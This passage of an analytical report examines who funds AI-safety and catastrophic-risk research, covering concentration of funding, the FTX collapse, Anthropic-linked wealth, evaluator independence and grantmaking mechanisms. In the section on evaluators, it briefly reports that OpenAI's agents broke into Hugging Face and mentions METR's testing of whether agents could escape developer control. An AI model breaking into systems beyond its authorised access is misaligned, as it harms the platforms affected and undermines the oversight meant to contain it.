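The most convincing reply is that much of the research serves both purposes. In October 2019, weeks before Covid-19 appeared, the Johns Hopkins center ran Event 201, a pandemic exercise paid for by Open Philanthropy. Officials and executives responded to an imaginary coronavirus that spread from animals and killed 65 million people. Coefficient's 2026 call for biosecurity proposals is about catastrophic engineered threats, but it gives priority to protective equipment and clean indoor air, which would also work against influenza. The overlap is smaller in other areas. A study of why a government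 might secretly restart a small weapons programme is harder to present as protection against the end of civilisation, so Lentzos's worry is strongest for such questions.

AI may now be crowding out biosecurity, as extreme scenarios crowded out other work within biosecurity. Of the money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025, 86 percent went to AI and 7 percent to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, which classified 89 organisations based on their websites. Coefficient also steers AI research openly. In September it published a list of AI safety organisations it would like someone to found, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Publishing these preferences is better than keeping them private because others can dispute them. But when the same foundation supplies half the money, its list comes close to being a plan for the field.

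### The collapse of the Future Fund

For most of 2022 the field seemed to be becoming less dependent on Open Philanthropy. In February the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues at his exchange, FTX, launched the Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion. It distributed money very quickly, partly through regranting. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, and by September it had committed about $160 million.

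In early November customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, which could not repay them. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

| Sum | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| $100 million to $1 billion | The Future Fund's plan for 2022 |
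| About $160 million | Committed by September, an unknown part of it never paid |
| $26.8 million | Paid to Effective Ventures in 2022, which later returned the same amount |
| $6.5 million | Paid to the Center for AI Safety, and investigated by the bankruptcy estate |
| $1.25 million | Paid to the Alignment Research Center, which said it would return the money |

The unpaid promises hurt people who had left jobs or hired staff because of them. Grants that had been paid carried a less familiar risk, because in a US bankruptcy the people winding up the company can try to recover payments made in the two years before it failed. A charity may therefore have to return a grant it has already spent. Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity for several effective altruist organisations, agreed in a settlement to pay the estate as much as it had received in 2022 from FTX and its foundation.

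Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost their funding to apply for help, but it was also less able to help because shares in Meta (formerly Facebook), the source of Moskovitz's fortune, lost almost two-thirds of their value that year. In November it paused most new commitments for long-term risks while it decided how much more selective to be. The field's two largest sources of money had both depended on risky technology assets, and both shrank in the same year.

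The Future Fund had made the field less concentrated, as measured by an index on which one funder scores 1 and two equal funders score 0.5. The index doesn't measure how likely a donor's wealth is to last, or how likely two donors are to lose their wealth together. Grantees can also survive a donor's slow exit much more easily than a sudden one. The MacArthur Foundation, for example, gave its nuclear security grantees about two years' notice.

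### Coefficient Giving and the new AI fortunes

Coefficient is on track to give $2 billion to all causes this year, twice as much as in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith's (2026) interview with chief executive Alexander Berger. Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion late last year, with about another $10 billion already in the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. Together, these sums would cover $2 billion a year for about ten years, even if they earned nothing.

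But Coefficient may not stay dominant, because there are now potential donors with far larger fortunes. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches its employees' gifts of stock. If the founders gave a tenth of the $112 billion to AI safety over ten years, they would give about $1.1 billion a year, slightly more than Coefficient expects to spend on all catastrophic risks in 2026.

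None of this money is certain. World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, drawing on the company's listing documents, reports that the founders' pledges are voluntary and revocable, with no dates and no named recipients. Most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until the spring. The value of the founders' pledges also depends on the company's valuation. Early this year, Transformer estimated that the same 80 percent was worth $37.8 billion, based on a company valuation of $380 billion. Its value tripled in about nine months, although the founders had not pledged a larger share.

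The OpenAI Foundation is further along, at least in announcements. By late September it had made seven commitments worth $815 million across all its programmes, which include curing diseases, and had paid out nearly $200 million. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by 1 November it had not published a list of those grants.

Whether the new donors reduce concentration depends on how they give. Suppose Anthropic's founders and employees add $1 billion for AI safety next year, while every other funder gives the same as in 2026. If all the new money goes through Coefficient, its share rises to 70 percent and the concentration score to 0.51. If 100 of the new donors give $10 million each and choose their own grants, Coefficient's share falls to 35 percent and the score to 0.14.

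Coefficient has prepared for the first outcome. It now advises outside donors and runs funds open to people who give more than $250,000 a year. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and said in July that he did not expect it to have an overwhelmingly dominant role. New donors still have good reason to use it, because few people with demanding jobs can assess hundreds of grants. Other advisers are available, and Lightcone Commons, a new pooled fund, spreads decisions across more than a dozen evaluators.

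A hundred separate donors could still think alike. Many Anthropic employees belong to the same circles as the researchers they would fund, so the money would come from within the community. Leicht writes in *The Flood*, an essay on the politics of the windfall, that Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups, which use much the same tactics and have every incentive to keep newcomers out. If he is right, even new donors who chose independently would find few alternatives to fund.

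Large donors could also lose their money at the same time. If 100 donors each had an independent 10 percent chance of stopping within two years, the field would almost certainly not lose more than half of them. If they would all stop when one company's shares collapsed, a 10 percent chance of that collapse would be a 10 percent chance of losing everything they gave. The 10 percent figure is not much better than a guess. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years. One respondent quoted an estimate of 10 percent from Claude, Anthropic's own product, but would have guessed higher themselves.

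An 80 percent fall would leave the founders' pledge worth about $22 billion, still more than Moskovitz and Good Ventures have between them. So a crash need not leave the field poorer than it was before the listing. The main danger is that organisations will hire staff and rent buildings based on the higher figure, as some did in 2022. Anthropic differs from FTX in that it sells a real product, and a fall in its share price would not by itself give anybody a claim on grants its employees had already made.

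One of Chen's respondents suggested that the link to share prices might not matter much, since safety funding would be less valuable if AI had stalled. This argument is reasonable if share prices fall because the technology has slowed, but it doesn't hold if they fall for another reason, such as a price war between AI companies, while the models keep improving.

Donors with little connection to the AI companies have also started giving, but in smaller amounts. The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors and accepts none from major AI companies or their employees. In September, the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years. Together, their funds account for about 6 percent of the money expected this year.

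### Who pays the people who test AI

The link between safety funding and AI shares matters most for organisations that judge AI companies. When OpenAI's agents broke into the platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI asked Redwood Research, a nonprofit, to help analyse the incident. Coefficient had given Redwood $36 million the previous November. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on their market value. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* warns more pointedly that one company's workforce could become the main source of money for the bodies meant to oversee it.

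Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, led the revision of Anthropic's safety policy in February. The policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic, but Karnofsky acknowledged that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every test cited in 75 system cards, the reports that companies publish about new AI models. Of 519 evaluations, 68 percent were the companies' own. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and some had received money from the developers they assessed. The outside evaluators' funding came from a small group of recurring donors, companies and governments, and was more concentrated than chance would produce. The study could count only the relationships that evaluators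 and funders disclose.

Some of the large donors have owned Anthropic shares. The company's 2021 announcement of its $124 million funding round named Tallinn as the lead investor and listed Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic) among the others. Funders connected with these four investors account for about 64 percent of the AI safety money expected this year. The announcement doesn't show whether the four still own their shares.

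The best-documented holding is that of Tuna and Moskovitz, who moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025 to direct any profit to charity and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", as Tuna told Forbes India. The magazine estimated the stake at $500 million late last year, and if the vehicle has kept the shares, they must now be worth several times as much. Neither the couple nor their foundation has a stake in OpenAI. In October Coefficient added a rule that, by default, it gives its shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its work on AI policy does not affect its own finances.

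These steps remove personal gain as a motive, but a donor who holds shares through a charity has more to give when the share price rises, and may want it to rise for that reason. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it in order to serve Anthropic's interests. A foundation could also reject a protest group because it thinks a pause is a bad idea or the tactics are poor, and we cannot infer the reason from the refusal alone. In Redwood's case, the shares would if anything have given the donor a reason to want a harsher evaluation, since Redwood was examining a competitor of Anthropic. Nobody has identified an evaluation that was softened to please a donor.

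Redwood's accounts show how few sources of money an evaluator may have. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found that Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when its expenses were $2.9 million. The drop was less severe than it looks, because American charities often record all of a multi-year grant in the year it is promised, and Redwood also had reserves. But an organisation with a broad base of supporters would not report revenue of $22,060.

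Evaluators have adopted different rules to protect their independence. METR, which tests whether AI agents could escape their developers' control, takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, written by METR's founder, describes an earlier, less strict policy of accepting gifts from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and the total stayed below half of METR's funding. METR could still hardly do its work without large amounts of free access to the companies' models, which a company could withdraw. It also accepts money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so an early investor in Anthropic can fund it even though a junior engineer there cannot.

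Epoch AI sells its services to AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and relies on editorial independence and disclosure. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems for testing models, but Epoch AI disclosed this only around the time OpenAI announced a record score on it in December 2024. Epoch AI now promises to disclose all sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. It also invests part of its own reserves in AI and semiconductor shares, reasoning that this will give it more money in the futures where its work matters most. These investments are sensible insurance against being too small when AI advances quickly, but they give an organisation that informs the public about AI a financial interest in the industry's success.

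METR's stricter rule costs it donations, and will soon cost it more. Anthropic has some 5,300 employees, many of them newly rich and unusually interested in the kind of work METR does, and METR has to turn down their donations. Its other supporters include Britain's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. Neither body's budget depends on a share price, though both belong to governments that want AI companies to invest in their economies.

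## What small funders can do

Small donors cannot replace a foundation that supplies half of a field's money, but they can fund some things that the foundation misses. A funder can be small because it supplies little of the field's money, or because it cannot afford to investigate much. Someone who gives $100,000 a year to AI safety supplies about 0.005 percent of the $1.85 billion expected in 2026. Spending another 5 percent, or $5,000, on choosing grants would buy that donor 50 hours of work at $100 an hour. For a foundation that gives $100 million, another 5 percent would be $5 million, enough for a permanent staff.

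A large fund can spend as little time investigating grants as a small donor does. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million in its main round this year, but it asked its part-time evaluators for only about 30 hours each.

### Grants that a large foundation would miss

One person with a budget can decide faster than a committee. The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes five months to decide on grants after its yearly deadline, according to *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critique by one of its 2026 recommenders. The fund therefore also gives budgets to individuals it calls speculators, who can approve grants during the main round. In a reply to the critique, the fund's staff reported that speculators had approved more than $8 million in April and May.

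Small funders can also make grants that a foundation would find too expensive to process. Suppose that checking and paying any grant costs a foundation $4,000 in staff time. That is 0.4 percent of a $1 million grant but four times the value of a $1,000 grant. Lightspeed Grants, a fast programme that Tallinn financed in 2023, made grants this small, including $1,000 for tools to study the inside of AI models, $2,200 for a podcast on AI risk and $3,000 for an AI safety group in Aachen (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

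A donor may also know something that a foundation's staff don't. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), a blogger who has been a recommender four times, advises people to give where they have such local knowledge. He reasons that projects with obvious merits have probably found money already. Those that still need it may have been turned down for good reasons, a problem known as adverse selection. A donor who has worked with an applicant and knows that other funders have never heard of them can avoid this problem.

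Some good projects lack money because the main funder has refused them. Coefficient Giving has declined to fund Holly Elmore's PauseAI US, but in 2023 Lightspeed Grants recommended $88,900 for Elmore's campaign for an AI moratorium. That year Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, also ended its support for part of the work of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) records a $370,000 "exit grant" for that part, alongside $2.59 million for LessWrong and new projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $410,000 for Lightcone late that year and $1.3 million in 2025. In both cases the applicant had another possible source of money because a second funder disagreed with the first.

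Finally, some recipients cannot take money from the donors who hold most of the money. METR, for example, can accept money from a dentist but not from an Anthropic engineer. US charities may not pay for election campaigns, and foundations face extra rules when they support companies or individuals. A private donor who does not need a tax deduction has more freedom to fund these.

Small gifts can also bring in money from larger funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that about $9.7 million of the fund's $34.3 million was offered as matching pledges. Tallinn pays these only if other people give too. At a one-to-one rate, a $1,000 gift brings in another $1,000. But if the recipient would have raised enough to claim the whole pledge anyway, the gift brings in no extra matching money.

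### Little checking and short grants

Small funders often cannot evaluate applications in depth. ACX Grants, run from the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, received 654 applications in its 2025 round and funded 42. According to *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), it turned down some good ideas because it could not evaluate them deeply enough. *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024) reports that it passed over several applications on AI alignment in the previous round for the same reason. Rejecting applications that a funder cannot assess is responsible, but a good project can miss out on funding because it is hard to assess.

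The Survival and Flourishing Fund has the same problem on a larger scale. It had about 200 applications this year, up from about 120 in 2025. A recommender who split 30 hours equally among them would have nine minutes for each. The fund's staff point out that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50, which allows 36 minutes each, and that they divided the closer investigations among themselves. The critic nevertheless believed they had read no application in full, and said that recommenders often relied on AI summaries. Mowshowitz has sometimes spent several times the official 30 hours and still felt short of time.

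Small grants are usually also short. A $50,000 grant pays one researcher for perhaps half a year, and the researcher has to start looking for the next grant well before the money runs out. Mowshowitz argues that this distracts people and pushes them towards work whose value outsiders can easily see. He recommends unconditional grants to individuals the donor trusts. He has a personal stake in the idea, since anonymous donors fund his blog with almost no conditions. Unconditional grants also suit only donors who know the recipient well, because the donor cannot correct a mistake later.

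When many funders run separate competitions, applicants repeatedly write similar proposals. The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, which pools money for work on nuclear risk, received nearly 500 applications to its first open call and chose 12, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). The winners shared $5.44 million. If each application took 40 hours, the unsuccessful ones took almost ten years of full-time work in total.

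### The unilateralist's curse

Having many funders is dangerous when a project could do harm. If any one of them can start the project alone, whether it goes ahead depends on the most optimistic one. This is called the unilateralist's curse, and it can happen even when every funder means well.

Suppose five funders independently consider funding the publication of a study that would help attackers more than defenders. Each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one makes this mistake and funds it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. The funders could agree to pay only if three of them approve, but this rule would also block good projects that most funders fail to appreciate. The table includes one such project, which each funder has a 30 percent chance of recognising as good.

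| Who decides | Chance that the harmful project gets money | Chance that the good project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| A single funder | 10% | 30% |
| Any one of five funders | 41% | 83% |
| Three of the five must agree | 1% | 16% |

Whether a single funder should be free to back a project depends on how much harm the project could do. If a funder is too optimistic about a study of grain storage and it fails, some money is wasted but nobody is harmed, so it makes sense to let any funder go ahead. A study of how to make a virus more contagious could harm people who had no say in it. A small donor who receives such a proposal should find out who else has seen it and why they declined it.

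The example assumes that the funders make independent mistakes. Funders who read the same blogs and consult the same experts will make many of the same mistakes. This weakens the curse, but it also makes each funder less likely to spot a good project that the others missed.

### How the S-process divides money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a method called the S-process, short for "simulation process", to combine several people's judgements without a vote. It works in five steps:

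1. Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good the next dollar would do as the applicant's total grows.
2. The recommenders compare and discuss their curves, and revise them.
3. Each funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much money to entrust to each.
4. A program lets the recommenders take turns, each time giving a small sum to the applicant for whom their curve is now highest.
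5. The funders look at the result and can change the final amounts.

Suppose that funders A and B have $50,000 each, and each relies on a single recommender. The funders receive three applications. Both recommenders like a tool for screening DNA orders. They score its first dollar at 10, and the score falls in a straight line to zero at $100,000. A's recommender also likes a model of nuclear war, and B's also likes a study of AI control. Each of these two projects starts at 6 and reaches zero at $60,000.

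At first both funders give only to DNA screening. Once screening has $40,000, its next dollar scores 6, the same as the first dollar for the other projects. From then on, A splits its money between screening and the nuclear model, and B between screening and the AI study. When both have spent their $50,000, the next dollar scores 4 at all three projects.

The table shows this result and two ways to distort it.

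| Case | DNA screening | Nuclear model | AI study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | $60,000 (half from each) | $20,000 from A | $20,000 from B |
| A's recommender understates the value of screening | $50,000 ($10,000 from A, $40,000 from B) | $40,000 from A | $10,000 from B |
| The screening team exaggerates how much it can use | $90,000 (half from each) | $5,000 from A | $5,000 from B |

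In the second case, A's recommender claims that the score for screening starts at 7 and falls to zero at $70,000. B then pays for most of the screening, which leaves A more money for the nuclear model. By their true curves, A gains about 3 percent and B loses about 17 percent. In the third case, the screening team persuades both recommenders that it could use $200,000, so the score for screening falls half as fast and the team gets most of the money.

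The recommenders' discussions are the main protection against both tricks. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that people can game the system somewhat, but not without it being obvious. That may be true of a recommender who suddenly loses interest in a popular project. An applicant who exaggerates how much money it can use is harder to detect, especially if nobody has time to read the whole application.

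Honest recommenders can also draw the wrong curves. The 2026 critic noticed that a colleague had drawn curves that set the value of money beyond $1.7 million at zero for every applicant. The colleague changed some of them after the critic objected. Another recommender, who thought the remark might be about them, replied that the figure had made more sense in context but endorsed the critique overall. The critic still guessed that the fund's choices achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget.

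The method deliberately favours projects that one recommender loves over projects that everyone mildly likes. This helps unusual ideas but also leaves the fund open to the unilateralist's curse. Recommenders can publicly disown a grant, which the fund then marks with an asterisk, but the grant can still go ahead. In 2025, two recommenders disowned a recommendation of $667,000 for a company called Ovelle Bio.

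Funders can give recommenders who impress them a lot of money to direct. The fund ran three groups of recommenders in 2025 and expected the three people in its "Freedom Track" to direct $2 million to $4 million, but they directed $14 million. Tallinn was the only funder in that round, so about 40 percent of the total was allocated based on his confidence in three people.

*Considerations against s-process philanthropy* compares the s-process with giving money to a foundation. A foundation's staff can follow a grantee for years, make private grants and attach conditions. They can also decide that a project ought to exist and look for someone to run it. Recommenders who serve for a few months can do little of this. In reply, a commenter pointed out that three to six recommenders usually return each year, and that the fund has permanent staff and a lasting group of 30 to 40 speculators. Oliver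 Habryka, the head of Lightcone Infrastructure, added that foundation staff share a reputation and so protect one another in front of the donor, while rival recommenders criticise each other's choices.

### Pooled funds and regranting

Habryka has built a new version of the S-process that is open to more donors. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), the July announcement, invites anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Donors can see all the applications and almost all the evaluations before they commit money. They can follow evaluators, choose projects themselves or bring their own evaluator.

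When two donors want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one has $100,000 and the other $300,000, and both want a project to receive $40,000 in total, they pay $10,000 and $30,000. Nobody can veto another donor's grant. A donor who promises money and doesn't send it within two months is barred from later rounds.

Habryka estimates that donors need about 10 hours to decide which evaluators to trust, or about 50 to choose projects directly. Evaluators receive 2 percent of the money they direct, and the platform takes 3 percent, so a donor who gives $100,000 through an evaluator pays another $5,000. That is a low price for expert advice, but the fee also gives evaluators a reason to recommend what donors already like, since one who directs $2 million earns $40,000. Some evaluators, such as Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,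 also lead organisations that seek grants in the same field.

Applicants answer only four questions, and the platform imports recent applications from other funds, which reduces duplicated work. Selected people also have their own budgets, from which they can make grants immediately. If one of them gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 the project wins in the next round refills that person's budget.

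Pooling alone does not make small donors important. The tentative list for the first round came to about $24 million. Tallinn had offered $10 million, on condition that others gave as much, and Moskovitz about $5 million, so two people supplied roughly 60 percent. The two smallest donors on the list, at about $200,000 and $100,000, supplied just over 1 percent. Pooling does give small donors access to the same applications and evaluators as Tallinn and Moskovitz, which they could hardly have afforded alone.

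The Long-Term Future Fund is an older way to pool money. Its managers choose the grants, so donors need to judge only the managers. The managers have long been short of time. In the fund's *December 2021* (2021), they explained that more grants and limited time had forced them to shorten their public explanations, and that they planned to describe most later grants in a single sentence. Donors who cannot read the reasons for a grant have to judge the managers by reputation.

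The fund also shows how hard it is to count independent funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $760,000 for it in late 2023, counting Lightspeed Grants. The fund itself planned to put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund planned to give the same amount. Caleb Parikh runs both funds and is an evaluator on the platform. Tallinn's money can therefore reach a researcher by several routes, and the same people may judge the researcher on more than one.

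Regranting, as at Manifund, uses local knowledge that the donor lacks, but it also lets a regrantor make a harmful grant without anyone else's agreement. Manifund publishes its projects, so outsiders can at least comment on them. It has also let ordinary members of the effective altruism community choose projects, with help from an anonymous donor. *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice Initiative* describes how one couple did their research over three "date nights" and published comments on every project, including those they did not support. The couple called their notes scrappy, but another donor could use them as a starting point.

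A newer platform, grantmaking.ai, is built mainly for that kind of sharing. It keeps a public database of AI safety projects that need money, where anyone can post an evaluation and donors can coordinate. This summer it offered $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000 for projects on existential risk from AI, according to *Open Thread 441*. Sharing evaluations saves donors work, but if they all trust the same one, they will all repeat its mistakes.

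### The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute has relied on small grants since Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded it in 2011. Baum's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists its main grants, but not all the money it has raised.

| Source | Years | Total listed |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon R. Irlam Charitable Foundation | 2017–2022 | $975,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2020–2024 | $450,000 |
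| US Department of Homeland Security | 2013–2016 | $185,000 |
| Future of Life Institute, Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy | 2015 | $100,000 |
| Global Challenges Foundation | 2014–2015 | $58,000 |
| Three others | 2011–2018 | $42,000 |

The listed total is about $1.8 million over 14 years, or roughly $130,000 a year. The institute had several sources of money, but one family-sized foundation gave 54 percent of the total, about the same as Coefficient's share of AI safety funding.

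Homeland Security gave the institute four grants of $35,000 to $50,000. Three paid for successive stages of an analysis of catastrophic risks from new technologies, and the fourth paid for a study of failures in computer authentication. A security department can therefore act as a small funder and pay an independent group to study catastrophic risk directly. But all four grants were for specific projects, and the authentication study appears closer to the department's everyday work than to the institute's main subject.

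Private donors also influenced what the institute studied. All six Irlam grants were for work on AI. Baum, the institute's director, most wanted to do an "integrated assessment", a single study that would compare all the major risks and find the best ways to reduce them. In Baum (2015), *I am Seth Baum, AMA!*, a question-and-answer session with effective altruists, he explained that most institutional funders had programmes on only one risk at a time, so the institute was assembling the assessment from pieces of other projects. Baum was the only full-time employee and wanted up to about $1 million a year in funding.

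Baum said the biggest mistake so far was an "ad hoc, unfocused mix of projects". Baum did not blame the funders for this, but an organisation that depends on separate project grants has a reason to accept any project someone will fund. A small donor could have helped more by funding a year of Baum's preferred study than by commissioning another short report.

Baum tried to interest insurance companies in global catastrophes but concluded that it could not be done because there was no profit in it. Governments were easier to approach because they don't need to make a profit.

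The institute's income from the Survival and Flourishing Fund was also irregular. Baum lists $257,000 for 2021 and $53,000 for 2024. All of the 2024 money came from the Freedom Track, according to the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). The other two groups of recommenders gave the institute nothing, so a process that required broad agreement would probably have turned it down.

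### What small grants have achieved

Some small grants went to people whom larger funders later wanted to support. In 2021 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund recommended $50,000 for John Wentworth's research on AI alignment, and in 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $258,000 for it. The AI Futures Project got $505,000 from that fund's 2024 round, most of it on the advice of the Freedom Track. It then published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how advanced AI might develop, and in 2025 the main group of recommenders alone gave it $1.5 million.

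These successes are easy to pick out afterwards, and later funding does not prove that the work made a catastrophe less likely. In the second case, Tallinn paid both times. A larger grant may also reflect a recipient's growing reputation within the same community.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's fast grants allow a slightly better test, because recommenders later judge the same projects more slowly. In 2024 the recommenders endorsed more than four-fifths of the $4.8 million in fast grants, and about $0.85 million exceeded what they advised. This suggests that the speculators who made the grants lost little by deciding quickly. The fund also adjusts speculators' later budgets according to how their grants turn out in this kind of comparison. But the comparison measures agreement between two groups chosen by the same fund, and the recommenders could see which projects already had a fast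 grant.

A stronger test would be to track applicants who narrowly won a grant and those who narrowly lost. ACX Grants had 612 unsuccessful applicants in one round, enough for this comparison. If most of those who narrowly lost found money elsewhere or did the work anyway, the grants achieved less than the winners' records suggest.

### Small donors and the new AI money

If Anthropic's employees give away large sums, small donations will seem pointless for some grants. Suppose an organisation needs $1 million and Coefficient has decided to cover whatever it lacks. If a small donor gives $20,000, Coefficient gives $20,000 less, and the organisation still receives $1 million. The donor has in effect given the money to Coefficient to spend on its next-best project. The 2026 critic of the Survival and Flourishing Fund notes that Good Ventures, the foundation behind Coefficient, is often happy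 for other donors to skip the organisations it fully funds and support good projects it won't fund.

Such projects have not run out so far, at least according to Mowshowitz, an experienced judge of applications. He struggled to find worthy ones in 2021, found plenty in 2024, and in 2026 wanted far more money to go to the chosen projects. Funding grew quickly over those years, but the number of good applicants seems to have grown faster.

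Mowshowitz expects most of the new donors to be busy people with expertise in other subjects. They are likely to choose safe, well-known organisations or cautious intermediaries, and to miss strange or very small projects. If so, they will leave many of the gaps that small donors now fill. They could instead hire good evaluators, or join a platform like Lightcone Commons, and fill those gaps themselves.

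A small donor's judgement may be worth more than the donor's money. Someone who gives an unknown researcher $5,000, follows the work for six months and publishes an honest account of it could help a much richer donor decide whether to give $500,000. Such accounts are most useful if they also cover grants that failed.

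## Academic standards under each kind of funding

Few donors or officials who pay for research on catastrophic risk could test a model of smoke from burning cities or repeat an experiment on an AI system. They rely on academic standards, under which other researchers check the work. In peer review, independent experts read a study before publication and can ask for changes. Open methods and data let readers see how the researcher reached a result, and in replication, another team repeats the work. Researchers disclose their interests so that readers know who paid and who might gain. Researchers also need to be free to publish results their funder will dislike.

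The table gives the usual position under each kind of funder, though there are many exceptions.

| Standard | Private donors | Civil science agencies | Defence and security agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Seldom a condition of the grant | Experts review proposals and favour applicants with journal papers | Officials judge proposals; few people can review secret results |
| Open methods and data | Varies by donor | NSF grantees must make their papers free to read | Open for fundamental research, closed for classified work |
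| Replication | Seldom funded | Seldom funded | Seldom funded, though two laboratories may study the same question |
| Disclosure of interests | Mostly up to researchers and journals | Federal rules apply to many institutions | Outsiders cannot check it for classified work |
| Unwelcome results | No veto, but researchers may fear for the next grant | Free to publish under a grant | Free for fundamental research; some contracts require approval |

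A civil agency's peer review is easy to overrate, because its reviewers judge a plan and not the finished study. The agency encourages review of results indirectly, since its reviewers look at what applicants have published and a researcher who wants another grant therefore needs journal papers. A donor who already knows the applicant can do without that evidence, so a researcher who depends on such donors loses little by skipping journals.

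Even the review of proposals may be losing influence in Washington. This year Representative George Whitesides suggested that White House appointees were approving NSF awards, according to AIP, a physics organisation. A witness did not know whether this was true, and the NSF declined to comment. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, testified that no such review had taken place. In August the House Science Committee Democrats' *Letter to Dir. Kratsios on OSTP Initiative* (2026) accused him of apparently misleading the committee about where unspent NSF money was going.

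Disclosure rules are strictest for public health money. A federal regulation requires every institution that receives it to identify and manage its researchers' conflicts of interest. RAND describes how it does this in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research* (2026). The regulation does not cover gifts from private donors, although institutions can apply their own rules to them. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), the behavioural scientist Sunita Sah said that disclosure improves advice only where professionals already expect to put the client or reader first. Funding statements also leave out friendships and shared beliefs, which matter in a field with so much community funding.

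### What the field has published

*The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), by Jehn, Engler and colleagues, is the fullest survey of the field's output. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work, for "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk", and found 3,437 documents. They then linked documents that cite the same sources, a method called bibliographic coupling. They gave a shared reference less weight if many documents in the set cited it, so two papers that both cite a rarely cited study of crop failure count as more similar than two that both cite a widely cited book.

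A program sorted the linked documents into groups. The researchers read titles and abstracts and removed groups on other subjects, such as papers that use "existential risk" to describe a patient's illness. They kept 1,105 documents in ten groups, on topics including AI, climate change, pandemics, governance, and food security after a disaster.

The literature grew roughly 23 percent a year, from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Output fell in 2020 in most groups but rose in the one on pandemics, probably because Covid-19 drew researchers away from other work. In a typical year, about a quarter of the publications are on AI and slightly fewer are on climate change.

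Nuclear war has no group of its own. Jehn and colleagues also found little on asteroids or ecosystem collapse, and no document that studied war between great powers as a global catastrophic risk. But the search could find only work that uses the field's own terms, so it missed the best-known recent studies of nuclear winter and even a paper by Jehn on growing seaweed for food after a nuclear war. Scientists had studied nuclear war and asteroids for decades before anyone spoke of global catastrophic risk, so those gaps partly reflect different vocabulary and limited contact between researchers. The shortage of work on ecosystem collapse surprised the team more, given how likely and how large the damage could be.

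The field also draws its authors from a narrow group. Authors in the United States and Britain contribute about 60 percent of the publications, about three-quarters of the authors are men, and none of the ten most prolific is a woman. A few authors write most of the field's papers on food security. The field has no journal of its own, so authors have to publish in other disciplines' journals, whose referees may know little about catastrophic risk.

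Jehn's team did not grade the documents or sort them by funder, so their survey cannot show whether donors pay for better or worse research than governments do. The survey itself had community funding, from Open Philanthropy, and Jehn works at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, one of the four institutions the team found to be central to the field. But the team disclosed their funding, published their data and code, and criticised the field's narrowness. Peer review also improved the paper. An early draft traced the field's interest in AI to the field's origins, and the team rewrote the passage after a referee objected that the 2002 paper that introduced the term "existential risk" had only one paragraph on AI.

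### Research that begins on a forum

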